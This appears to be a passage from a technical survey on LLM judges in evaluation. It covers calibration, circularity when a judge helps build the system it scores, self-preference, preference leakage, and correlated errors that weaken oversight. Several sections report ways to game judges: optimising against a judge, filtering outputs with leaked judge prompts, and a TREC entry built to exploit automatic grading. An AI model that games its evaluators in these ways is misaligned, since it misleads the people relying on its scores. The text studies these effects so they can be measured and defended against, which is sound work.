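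Dorner and colleagues examined a more modest form of targeting, which applies the correction separately within each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The ceiling stayed below 2 in every subject when GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude, and exceeded 2 in only six when Claude judged GPT-4. Later researchers have studied how to choose which answers people label. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, assigns more human ratings to the kinds of answers for which the judge predicts those ratings poorly, and calculates how many ratings a study needs to reach a given statistical power.

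*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) selects answers for human review partly at random. Its intervals rely on these random audits, so they remain valid even when the judges are poor. In one experiment, the researchers reversed a shared influence on all the judges' verdicts for about 8% of items. The intervals remained valid, and the method still needed fewer human labels than the alternatives. Random audits therefore also protect against errors the judges share, although such errors still reduce the savings in human labels.

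Other work makes it easier to estimate the savings in advance. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derived conditions under which methods like PPI have strictly lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) calculates how many human labels a study without a judge would need to detect the same effects. In its simulations, using a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 made each human label equivalent to at least 1.36 labels without a judge, compared with a maximum of 1.67 from the formula. A developer with 400 labels and such a judge could therefore plan on the equivalent of about 540 labels.

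## What happens when the same judge sits in the system and in the test

A judge's calibration can go out of date when developers use the judge to build the candidate it will score. They may train the candidate on the judge's scores, keep whichever prompt the judge scores highest, or run the judge inside the product to choose between drafts. This circularity can also arise when they use a closely related model in place of the judge. It often improves the candidate but makes the measurement less reliable, so an evaluator has to separate the two effects.

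### Splitting a reported gain

Suppose a developer changes a candidate and its true accuracy goes from t to t′. The judge's sensitivity q₁ and specificity q₀ may change too, because the new answers may be easier or harder to judge. The change in the pass rate is then exactly

Δp = (q₁ + q₀ − 1)·Δt + t′·Δq₁ − (1 − t′)·Δq₀

Here q₁ and q₀ are the old values, and Δ means new minus old. The first term is the real improvement, scaled by Youden's J. The second is positive if the judge now passes a larger share of the good answers, and the third is positive if it now passes a larger share of the bad ones, but neither term reflects an improvement in the candidate.

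The candidate with 60% accuracy has a pass rate of 62% from a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. The developer then optimises the candidate against this judge. Its accuracy stays at 60%, but its wrong answers become more persuasive, so the judge's specificity falls to 0.60. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge still passes 540 good ones but now passes 160 bad ones instead of 80, which raises the pass rate to 70%. The first two terms of the formula are zero and the third is −0.40 × (−0.20) = 0.08, so the whole 8-point gain is false.

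If the developer corrects the new score with the old calibration, the error grows:

t = (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.714

The false gain is now 11.4 points, because the formula divides it by the old J of 0.70. A fresh calibration on the optimised candidate's own answers gives the right result:

t = (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60

The next table adds 95% intervals for 2,000 test answers and a calibration set of 200 good and 200 bad answers.

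| Method | Estimated accuracy after optimisation |
|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 70% ± 2.0 points |
| Old calibration | 71.4% ± 5.6 points |
| Fresh calibration | 60% ± 8.4 points |

In this example, an out-of-date calibration is worse than none because it moves the estimate further from the true value, and the interval still excludes that value. The interval from the fresh calibration is wider than the ±5.7 points before optimisation because J has fallen to 0.50.

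Specificity seems likely to suffer most. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models label search results as relevant or not. The models rated 19% to 45% of passages above the human label and 2% to 11% below it, depending on the model and the test collection. Lengthening passages that the models had first rated low, without changing their meaning, tended to raise their labels. A candidate optimised against such a judge can therefore gain passes just by padding its answers.

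Circularity can also bring a large real improvement. Suppose the developer takes the original candidate, has it answer each question repeatedly until the judge passes an answer, and submits that one. If every attempt has the same 60% chance of being right, 87% of the submitted answers are right, because 54 of every 62 passes are. (Real questions vary in difficulty, which would make the gain smaller.) The judge, however, passes 100% of the submitted answers. The formula divides the rise of 38 points as follows:

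| Source of the rise | Points |
|---|---|
| Real improvement in accuracy, from 60% to 87% | 19.0 |
| Higher sensitivity on the submitted answers | 8.7 |
| Lower specificity on the submitted answers | 10.3 |

The old calibration would put the accuracy at 114%. Recalibrating the judge would not help, because it now passes every answer, good or bad, which makes J zero. The selection has already used all the information in the judge's verdicts, so only another reference can measure the actual accuracy of 87%.

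### How researchers grade search engines

The best controlled evidence on circularity comes from document retrieval, the study of search engines. Researchers compare search engines using a collection of documents, a set of queries, and relevance judgements, which grade how well each document answers each query. NIST has organised such comparisons at its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) for more than thirty years. Research teams submit ranked lists of results, and trained assessors grade the results near the top. In recent tests, a passage gets 0 if it is unrelated to the query, 1 if it is related but contains no answer, 2 if it contains an unclear or buried answer, and 3 if it is devoted to the query and answers it.

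A common way to turn the grades into a score is *normalized discounted cumulative gain* (NDCG). In its simplest form, it is

NDCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1), divided by the same sum for the best possible order

where gᵢ is the grade of the passage at rank i. The logarithm makes a passage count for less the further down it appears. If a system returns passages with grades 0, 3 and 2, in that order, the sum is 2.89. The best order would give 4.26, so the NDCG is 0.68. A perfect ranking scores 1.

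*UMBRELA* (2024) introduced an open-source tool of the same name that uses a language model in place of human assessors. It reproduces the relevance judge for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The tool gives the model a query and a passage and prompts it to consider what the searcher probably wanted and how well and how reliably the passage meets that need. The model then grades the passage from 0 to 3.

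Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, tested UMBRELA, running on GPT-4o, at TREC 2024. The study covered 77 submissions from 19 teams and 301 queries, and NIST's assessors graded passages for 27 of the queries in the traditional way. The researchers ranked the submissions once by UMBRELA's grades and once by the assessors' grades, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On NDCG for the top 20 results, tau was 0.89, so the rankings disagreed on only about one pair in eighteen. They also tried two hybrid methods, in which assessors either saw only the passages that UMBRELA had not rejected or edited UMBRELA's grades, but neither method agreed better with the traditional ranking.

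Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's grades "can replace fully manual judgments" for scoring whole systems. The evidence for that use is strong, but on single queries tau averaged only 0.55, so much of the agreement comes from averaging over queries. UMBRELA was also more lenient than the assessors. It graded 33% of the passages for the 27 queries as non-relevant, compared with their 52%, yet the two rankings of whole systems still largely agreed. Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Judging the Judges*, which compared 42 sets of model-generated relevance labels. Many of the sets produced consistent system rankings but different absolute scores.

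### Reranking with the judge

In many search engines, a fast method collects some passages, and a slower model, called a reranker, puts them in a better order. The reranker and the judge both estimate how relevant a passage is to a query. Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, used eight rerankers as judges and found that they matched or beat UMBRELA's agreement with human assessors in roughly 40% to 50% of comparisons. As judges, the rerankers also tended to rate their own rankings highest.

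Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, examined what would have happened at TREC 2024 if every team had used UMBRELA as its reranker. Few of the actual submissions contained anything like a model judge, so the tau of 0.89 was little evidence about systems that do. Clarke and Dietz sorted each submission's results by the grades UMBRELA had already given them, keeping the original order for ties. They then scored the new rankings twice, once with UMBRELA's grades and once with the assessors'.

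Reranking consistently improved the submissions' grades from the human assessors. This improvement is real, because those grades played no part in the reranking. The researchers' team had also entered the competition with a list that reranked the organisers' baseline using a similar prompt. It placed 4th by human grades, while the baseline placed 9th. A developer who wants a better search engine therefore has good reason to build in a model judge.

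Twelve of the reranked systems scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA's grades, which suggests almost perfect search engines, but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human grades. The UMBRELA scores are so high because the same grades both sort the passages and score them. The order is therefore perfect by construction, and a system loses points only for passages it never found. The gap of at least 0.23 between UMBRELA and human scores is also far larger than usual. Among the original submissions, Clarke and Dietz singled out one as an outlier because it scored 0.81 by UMBRELA's grades and 0.63 by human grades, a gap of only 0.18.

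The rankings also agreed less after reranking. The table gives Kendall's tau between the UMBRELA and human rankings for the best systems.

| Systems compared | Tau before reranking | Tau after reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

Among the top 60 systems, the share of pairs ranked in opposite orders rose from 8% to 18%. Among the top 20, it rose much less, from about 24% to 28%. UMBRELA was therefore already poor at ordering the best systems before anyone used it for reranking, and circularity accounts for only a small part of that weakness.

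Even the fall from 0.84 to 0.63 may overstate the bias. After reranking, systems that found the same passages put them in nearly the same order, so the systems differ less and any judge would have more trouble ranking them. The human grades are also noisy because they cover only 27 queries, and Clarke and Dietz give no error bars. The negative figure for the top five comes from only ten pairs of systems, seven of which the human and model grades rank in opposite orders. The inflated scores are much stronger evidence of bias, because neither small differences between systems nor noise can explain a gap of more than 0.2 in twelve systems at once.

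The simulation is extreme in that it used the same verdicts that later scored the systems. A developer who ran UMBRELA separately would get slightly different grades and somewhat less inflation. But a developer can gain from circularity without using exactly the same judge. Clarke and Dietz's team had built another entry, uwc1, to exploit automatic grading. It collected the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them with a different prompt, and had the model compare the best ones in pairs. uwc1 ranked 5th under UMBRELA's grades and 28th under the assessors' grades.

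Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, took another approach. They compared model rerankers with an "oracle", a ranking that they sorted by the human grades themselves. These are some of the NDCG scores for the top ten results on queries from TREC 2019:

| Ranking | Scored by human grades | Scored by Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Reranked by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
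| Reranked by RankT5, a smaller specialised model | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.506 | 0.712 |

The oracle scored well above both rerankers on human grades but below both on the judge's. RankT5 is a different model from the judge, though Google made both, so a candidate can benefit from resembling the judge even if the judge isn't part of it.

However, the oracle is circular too. It was sorted and scored using the same human grades, so its 0.892 reflects the assessors' mistakes and personal tastes as well as real quality. A second group of assessors would probably give it a lower score. The reversal is good evidence that the rerankers share some of the judge's errors, but how far they really are behind the oracle can't be determined from the table. Measuring that would require sorting by one assessor's grades and scoring by another's.

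### When the prompt or the answer key leaks

Human-written answer keys seem to protect against this problem because they come from outside the models. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents and writes a report with citations. To test it, evaluators often list the key facts that a good report should contain, known as nuggets, and have a judge check which of them appear. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much protection a human-written list still gives when a developer knows the judge's prompts or the list itself.

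The study used a 2024 TREC task with 19 requests for reports and a collection of ten million documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi. For each request, assessors read the relevant documents and wrote 10 to 20 questions with answers, without help from a language model. The judge was Auto-ARGUE, run here with Llama 3.3 70B. It checks whether each sentence of a report answers one of the questions and whether the cited document supports the sentence.

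The researchers built a RAG system called Crucible with the same kind of evaluation in mind:

1. Crucible retrieves documents and writes its own list of questions and answers about the key facts in them.
2. For each fact, it extracts passages that contain the answer and writes self-contained sentences from them.
3. It selects up to 1, 5 or 20 of the best sentences per fact, depending on the length of the report, and cites the source of each.

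The basic version of Crucible has no access to the judge's prompts or the assessors' list. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) presents it as a serious design for writing reports. The baselines were GPTResearcher, which passes the top documents to a model; BulletPoints, one of the best systems in the original competition; and GINGER, which also works from key facts but came from a different task with a different evaluation. Basic Crucible beat GINGER by 16% to 100%, depending on the measure. Dietz and colleagues attribute the lead to knowledge of the evaluation framework. But the two systems also differ in design, and a system built for a task should do better at it, so this comparison alone can't separate good engineering from inflated scores.

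The leaks are a cleaner test because each version of Crucible differs from the basic one in a known way. With leaked prompts, Crucible ran its draft sentences through the judge's checks and discarded those that failed. With leaked facts, it used the assessors' list of facts instead of its own. The changes below are relative to basic Crucible, and the ranges cover short, medium and long reports.

| What Crucible had | Measure | Change |
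|---|---|---|
| Prompt for checking citations | Citations that support their sentence | +18% to +20% |
| Prompts for checking citations and the facts in source passages | Citations that support their sentence | +24% to +33% |
| Prompt for checking facts | Key facts per sentence | +11% to +140% |
| Prompt for checking facts | Sentences that contain a key fact | +3% to +7% |
| Assessors' key facts | Share of key facts covered | +44% to +59% |

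The prompts usually lowered the share of key facts covered, because the filters only remove sentences. When Crucible had both the prompts and the facts, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on all four measures.

Some of this improvement may be real, because better citations make a better report even if the developer used the evaluator's prompt to find the bad ones. The researchers compared two reports on lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, one from basic Crucible and one from the version with both leaks. They disagreed about which report contained more relevant facts. One researcher found the second report's citations more faithful, and the team recommends that future systems adopt the citation filter. But they compared only one pair of reports, and they had built the system themselves.

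Results from TREC 2025 give better evidence of inflation. In one task, which Auto-ARGUE graded, the citation filter raised Crucible's support score from 0.83 to 0.99, and the various approaches all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another task, where people checked the citations, the team's methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The automatic scores thus no longer showed differences that people could see. The two tasks used different material, so the gap between 0.99 and 0.80 does not measure the inflation.

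### Why new labels cannot repair a leaked key

A leaked prompt and a leaked answer key require different remedies. A candidate that has the prompt can select sentences that the judge wrongly accepts, which lowers the judge's specificity, as in the earlier example. People who relabel the candidate's sentences will find these errors.

When the system has the key, the judge may make no errors. The researchers read Crucible's reports and found that the sentences did contain the facts on the list, so a fresh calibration against the same list would confirm the coverage of 0.99. But the assessors meant their 10 to 20 questions as a sample of what a reader would want to know. A system that already has the list can cover it without being able to find important facts itself. The score is therefore accurate for the list but doesn't measure that ability, which is the measurand. To measure it, evaluators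 need new requests with a new key.

Developers may not need a leak to benefit if their system can guess part of the answer key. Crucible, working from its own list, correctly guessed one of the assessors' questions, about how much a court had ordered the chemical company Bayer to pay one plaintiff. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) call such guessable keys "predictable secrets" in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*. The danger is greater if a model drafts the key and people only remove the bad entries, because another model may draft much the same list. The Crucible experiments tested the extreme case, a full leak, and a system that guesses only some of the facts should gain less.

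An evaluator can measure the risk by asking a model to predict the key before the test. If many predictions match, the evaluator can score the candidates with the predicted key and see whether the ranking changes. A high match rate isn't always a fault, since some facts belong in any good report on a subject.

### What a judge from another family can fix

A common remedy is to take the judge, or the model that writes the key, from a different family than the candidate's model. This also reduces self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own or its relatives' outputs. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Walden and colleagues, 2026) tested this remedy on 59 systems from a report-writing task at TREC 2025, ten of which used Crucible with Llama. Either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama wrote the key facts, and Auto-ARGUE looked for those facts in the reports. The table gives Kendall's tau between the resulting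 rankings and two others.

| Who wrote the key facts | Agreement with people's facts, checked by Auto-ARGUE | Agreement with people's facts, checked by people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.734 | 0.505 |
| Llama | 0.319 | 0.505 |
| People | – | 0.578 |

The ten Crucible systems formed a distinct group with highly inflated scores when Llama wrote the facts, but not when Claude did. The remedy therefore looks clearly successful in the first column, but the second column, where people did all the work in the comparison ranking, shows no difference between the two sets of facts. A version of tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking is higher with Claude's facts (0.383) than with Llama's (0.287). Even people's facts reached only 0.578 when Auto-ARGUE did the checking, so changing who writes the facts does not remove the judge's errors.

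The experiment also changed two things at once. Claude is from a different family than Crucible's model, and it may also have written better facts, since Li and colleagues found Llama's facts less well suited to the person requesting the report. They expect that Claude's facts would inflate Crucible's scores in the same way if Crucible ran on Claude. If so, the protection comes from using different models for the system and the evaluator, and it lasts only until developers build with the evaluator's model.

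*User as Code* (2026) compares seven memory systems for personal assistants on questions about long conversations. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the answers for every system and also graded them. To check for bias, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 regrade all 7,700 answers with the same prompt. The rankings stayed stable, and on one of the two tests the judges agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa between 0.89 and 0.97 for each system. If anything, Gemini had slightly favoured the weaker competitors.

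The stable order supports the ranking, but it is weak evidence about the scores themselves. Gemini wrote the answers for all seven systems, so any preference for its own writing would have raised all their scores and left the order much the same. A second model also can't reveal errors that both judges share, and Kohli found many such errors even across model families.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends several further safeguards. An evaluator can reserve one model family for testing, or take a majority vote among several judges, leaving out any related to the candidate. Organisers can also hide the judge's identity and prompt. After the Crucible experiments, Dietz and colleagues similarly recommended platforms on which developers submit a system without seeing the evaluator's materials. Secrecy weakens traceability, because outsiders cannot examine a hidden judge. The organisers could publish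 everything once the test closes, but they would then need new materials for the next one.

Some tests can avoid relevance judging. The design-software company Canva, one of the case studies in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, has a model write a document along with queries from an imaginary user who wants to find that document again. Canva adds other documents, some of them similar, and checks whether the search engine returns the right one. The right answer is known from the start, and the search engine contains no language model that could share the tendencies of the model that wrote the test. Canva then checks promising changes in experiments with real users. The synthetic test works for finding a known item, but not for a query with many partly useful results.

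The evaluator needs human labels on answers from both the old and the new candidate to find out how much of a particular gain is real, because none of these measures shows that. Labelling a small sample of the answers that the judge passed is a useful first check. In the example at the start, bad answers made up 13% of the passes before optimisation and 23% afterwards. Labelling 200 passes from each version would detect a difference of that size about three times in four. If the share of bad answers among the passes rises along with the score, some of the new passes are bad answers, and the developer should recalibrate the judge before reporting a gain.

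## Bias between related models used as trainer, judge and candidate

A chain can be circular even if no model grades its own answers. Suppose a developer has GPT-4o write answers to thousands of prompts, trains a small candidate model on them, and has GPT-4 Turbo grade the candidate's answers. GPT-4 Turbo did not write the training data, but it belongs to the same family as the model that did. If it passes answers in that family's style too readily, the candidate's score will be too high.

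Four relations between judge and candidate can have this effect:

| Relation | Likely effect on the judge's errors |
|---|---|
| Same model | The candidate errs on questions that the judge also gets wrong, and writes the way the judge writes, so the judge passes more of its bad answers |
| Same family | The same effect, usually weaker |
| Candidate trained on the judge's outputs | The candidate copies the judge's style and format, so the judge passes more of its answers, good or bad |
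| Shared training data | Both models repeat the same misconceptions, which the judge therefore passes |

The judge's usual calibration is then wrong for related models. If the judge from the earlier examples has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 on a related model's answers, but the correction uses the usual 0.90 and 0.80, a related model with 60% accuracy gets a corrected score of 70%.

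### Self-preference or better answers?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) is an early study of self-preference. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised news articles, then each compared its own summaries with those by the other models and by people, without being told who wrote them. All three tended to prefer their own. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, the models' preference for them increased along with their ability to recognise them.

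The pairwise comparisons lacked human ratings of quality, so a model might have preferred its own summaries because they were better. Panickssery and colleagues note that the two models in each pair preferred their own summaries at rates that added up to more than 100%, so they could not both be right. But this can happen without favouritism. If GPT-4's summaries are better than Llama 2's in 80% of cases, GPT-4 may correctly prefer its own 80% of the time, while Llama 2 cannot tell the difference and picks its own half the time, for a total of 130%. Llama 2 in fact reversed 89% of its verdicts when the summaries swapped places.

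Researchers can separate favouritism from quality by using tasks with an answer key. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming tasks. Each of eleven judges compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, in both orders. The researchers then calculated two figures for the questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct. *Legitimate* self-preference is the share of the judge's votes for itself that were right. *Harmful* self-preference is how often the judge chose its own answer when it was wrong.

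A judge can have both a high legitimate share and a high harmful rate. Suppose a judge has the right answer on 90 of 100 such questions. It votes for itself on 87 of those 90, and on 8 of the 10 where it was wrong. Its legitimate share is 87 out of 95, or 92%, but its harmful rate is 80%. The strongest judges in the study followed this pattern. On the mathematics problems, about 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were right, yet it chose its own answer in 86% of the cases where that answer was wrong. Models that were better at solving the problems were also better judges overall, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tasks.

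The 86% still does not prove favouritism. A judge that could not solve a problem may also fail to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, kept the correct answer it was up against, and subtracted:

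excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

Here are some of the results, in percent and percentage points. For the summaries, the "wrong" one is the one that GPT-5, as referee, rated worse.

| Judge | Task | Picks its own wrong answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Knowledge | 62.0 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 21.4 | −3.8 |
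| Llama 3.3 70B | Knowledge | 65.4 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2 | −22.8 |

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. However, the average includes many small models, and several large ones still exceeded the control by about 20 points. Some of these figures are based on few cases (20 questions for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics). The control may also remove too much, because if some of the substitute answers came from models related to the judge, the subtraction would cancel part of any family bias.

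Whether a judge favours its own answers matters less for calibration than it may seem, because it can be unusually bad at grading them without favouring them. Suppose a judge catches 90% of wrong answers to questions it can solve and 40% of wrong answers to questions it cannot, whoever wrote them. Its own wrong answers are mostly to questions it cannot solve, so its specificity on them is about 0.40. If another candidate's wrong answers are split evenly between the two kinds of question, the judge's specificity on those is 0.65. Error rates measured on one candidate would therefore be wrong for the other.

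Having the judge reason step by step before giving its verdict may help. Chen and colleagues found that it substantially reduced harmful self-preference, and that models trained for long reasoning did best. But Roytburg and colleagues found that the benefit was inconsistent with the control in place, and that some Qwen judges got worse. Both results can be true if reasoning mainly makes a judge more accurate on hard questions, whoever wrote the answers, an improvement a developer would still want.

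### Measuring bias when there is no answer key

On open-ended tasks, human ratings can stand in for the key. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected answers from nine models to 596 prompts. Three trained people scored each answer on up to six qualities, such as completeness and correctness, and the nine models scored the answers too. The researchers then fitted a regression:

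judge's score = α + δ + β·S + γ·[own answer] + λ·[relative's answer] + η + ε

S is the average human score, α is a constant and ε is the remaining error. δ measures how lenient the judge is, β measures how closely it follows the human scores, and η measures the differences between the six qualities. Each bracket equals 1 if its description is true and 0 otherwise, so γ is the judge's bias towards itself and λ is its bias towards other models in its family. If β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero, the judge gives an answer with a human score of 0.5 a score of 0.40 if a model from another family wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

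GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models barely did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The biases were small, but most scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only about 0.02 apart, so self-bias of a similar size could reverse their order.

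These estimates depend on the human scores. Krippendorff's alpha among the raters averaged only 0.28, although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. Noise in S makes β too small, so the regression may count some of a judge's real superiority as self-bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this risk and repeated the analysis with scores from an unrelated model family instead of human scores. The results were similar, which is reassuring unless the model families share the same preferences.

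Without any outside scores, it is easy to compare the wrong numbers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four open-weight families compare answers from those families, and no judge saw its own answers. The obvious measure of bias is how much more often a judge chooses its own family than the others. But a judge from a strong family should do that anyway. The better comparison keeps the candidate fixed and changes the judge:

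| Candidate's family | Wins according to its own family's judge (%) | Wins according to the other three judges (%) | Difference (points) | Obvious measure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54 | 46 | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen | 62 | 54 | 8 | 16 |
| Yi | 50 | 42 | 8 | 0 |
| Llama | 54 | 51 | 3 | 6 |

Qwen and Yi are equally biased when the candidate is held fixed. The obvious measure makes Qwen look very biased and Yi look impartial, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

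Familiar text may partly explain the family effect. On average, the judges assigned about twice as much probability to each word or word fragment in a related model's answer as to one in an unrelated model's answer. Controlling for this difference reduced the effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues rightly do not call familiarity the cause, because similarity between related models has many other effects besides making their text familiar.

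### Current models

Newer models still show self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. All eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked the eight answers, which were anonymous and shown in random order. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did on average, and the mean difference was 1.22 places (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). In simulated consultations with patients, the figure was between 0.53 and 0.62.

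Part of the measured gap of 1.22 places arises because a judge that moves its own answer up must move others down, which makes the seven outside ranks slightly too low. If every judge raises its own answer by b places, the others fall by b/7 on average, and the measured gap is 8b/7. The bias itself is then about 1.07 places, which is still large in a list of eight. However, the seven outside judges include the author's sibling, which may also favour the answer and so hide some of the bias.

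Hiding the authors' names did not prevent the bias, and revealing them reduced it slightly, by 0.09 places. Because the study has no rankings from doctors, it shows that each judge ranks itself higher than the other judges rank it, but not how far each judge's ranking is from the right order.

In *User as Code*, a second judge from another family left the ranking unchanged, and *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026) found the same with newer models. Its original judge was a version of GPT-5.6, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked the five systems in the same order on two measures. The GPT judge even gave Claude's answers a bigger lead than the Claude judge did. The task probably explains the contrast with the medical study. Here the judges compared an answer with a stored correct one, which leaves little room for preference, whereas the medical judges had to choose the best of eight open-ended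 answers.

### Preference leakage

When a candidate learns from a model related to the judge, the judge may favour it for features it copied from its teacher. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested this as follows:

1. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote answers to the same 30,000 prompts.
2. The researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They started from versions without instruction training, to keep out the influence of other teachers.
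3. Two students with different teachers answered the questions of two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.
4. Both teachers judged which student's answer was better.

The leakage score compares the two teachers' verdicts on the same student. If its own teacher gives it a win rate of w and the other teacher gives it v, its excess is

(w − v) / (w + v)

and the score is the average excess of the two students. For example, if each teacher gives its own student 62% of the wins and the other student 38%, the score is 24%. The next table gives the scores for Mistral students, averaged over the two benchmarks, as the relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data becomes more distant.

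| Relation | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data from a model that learned from the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Data from a model that learned from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family, same series (GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, for instance) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance) | 2.8% |

All these scores come from students of GPT-4o and Gemini. With students of GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero even when the teachers were the judges. The score measures only how the judges differ. It would also be zero if both overrated the same style, so this result does not show that those two judges were fair.

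Leakage also depends on how the student learns. The score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the teachers only chose between pairs of answers for the student to learn from, and the leakage disappeared when the student only saw a few examples in its prompt. Mixing in human-written answers reduced the leakage in proportion to their share of the data, but no amount of the teacher's data was clearly safe.

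The judges did not seem to recognise their students. When asked directly, they did little better than guessing, and sometimes worse. But a small classifier could tell with 82% accuracy which of three teachers a student had, so the students' answers did contain clues to the teacher's identity. Many of these clues were in the style and format. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

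Leakage may also have affected the 6.39 that GPT-4 gave Vicuna-13B, because Li and colleagues count Vicuna among the students of GPT models. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model is the judge, than on a leaderboard of human votes. Three models are weak evidence, but they give another reason not to read the 6.39 as a measure of quality. Li and colleagues also tried to correct GPT-4's bias towards such students. Rewording the prompt or the answers did not help. Adjusting the judge's output with a held-out set worked best, lowering the bias from 17.8 points to 7.3.

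### Models that make the same mistakes

Two models can share errors without sharing a developer or a teacher, so their names are a poor guide to how independent they are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity from the models' answers. Their measure, CAPA, works like Cohen's kappa:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

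The observed agreement, c_obs, is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. They may both be right, or both be wrong and happen on the same wrong option. With average probabilities a and b on the correct answer and m options per question,

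c_exp = a·b + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (m − 1)

For two models with 80% accuracy and four options, c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. If they give the same answer to 80% of questions, their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, while a comparison based only on right and wrong does not.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong without an answer key. They measured each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judges on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate (51% against 41%). Judges generally gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with a correlation between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge after controlling for accuracy.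 Goel and colleagues point out that they could show only a correlation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its ability.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend among 349 models, and also found that models with the same developer or architecture agreed more on wrong answers. Faulty answer keys might explain some of the trend, because when the key is wrong, strong models that all give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake. If the trend is real and continues, independent judges will become harder to find as models improve.

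### Judges from other families, and panels

A judge from another family avoids the most direct favouritism, but its errors may be almost as strongly correlated with the first judge's as those of a judge from the same family. In Kohli's study of nine judges from seven families, the errors of two judges from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for judges from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between two judges from different families, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

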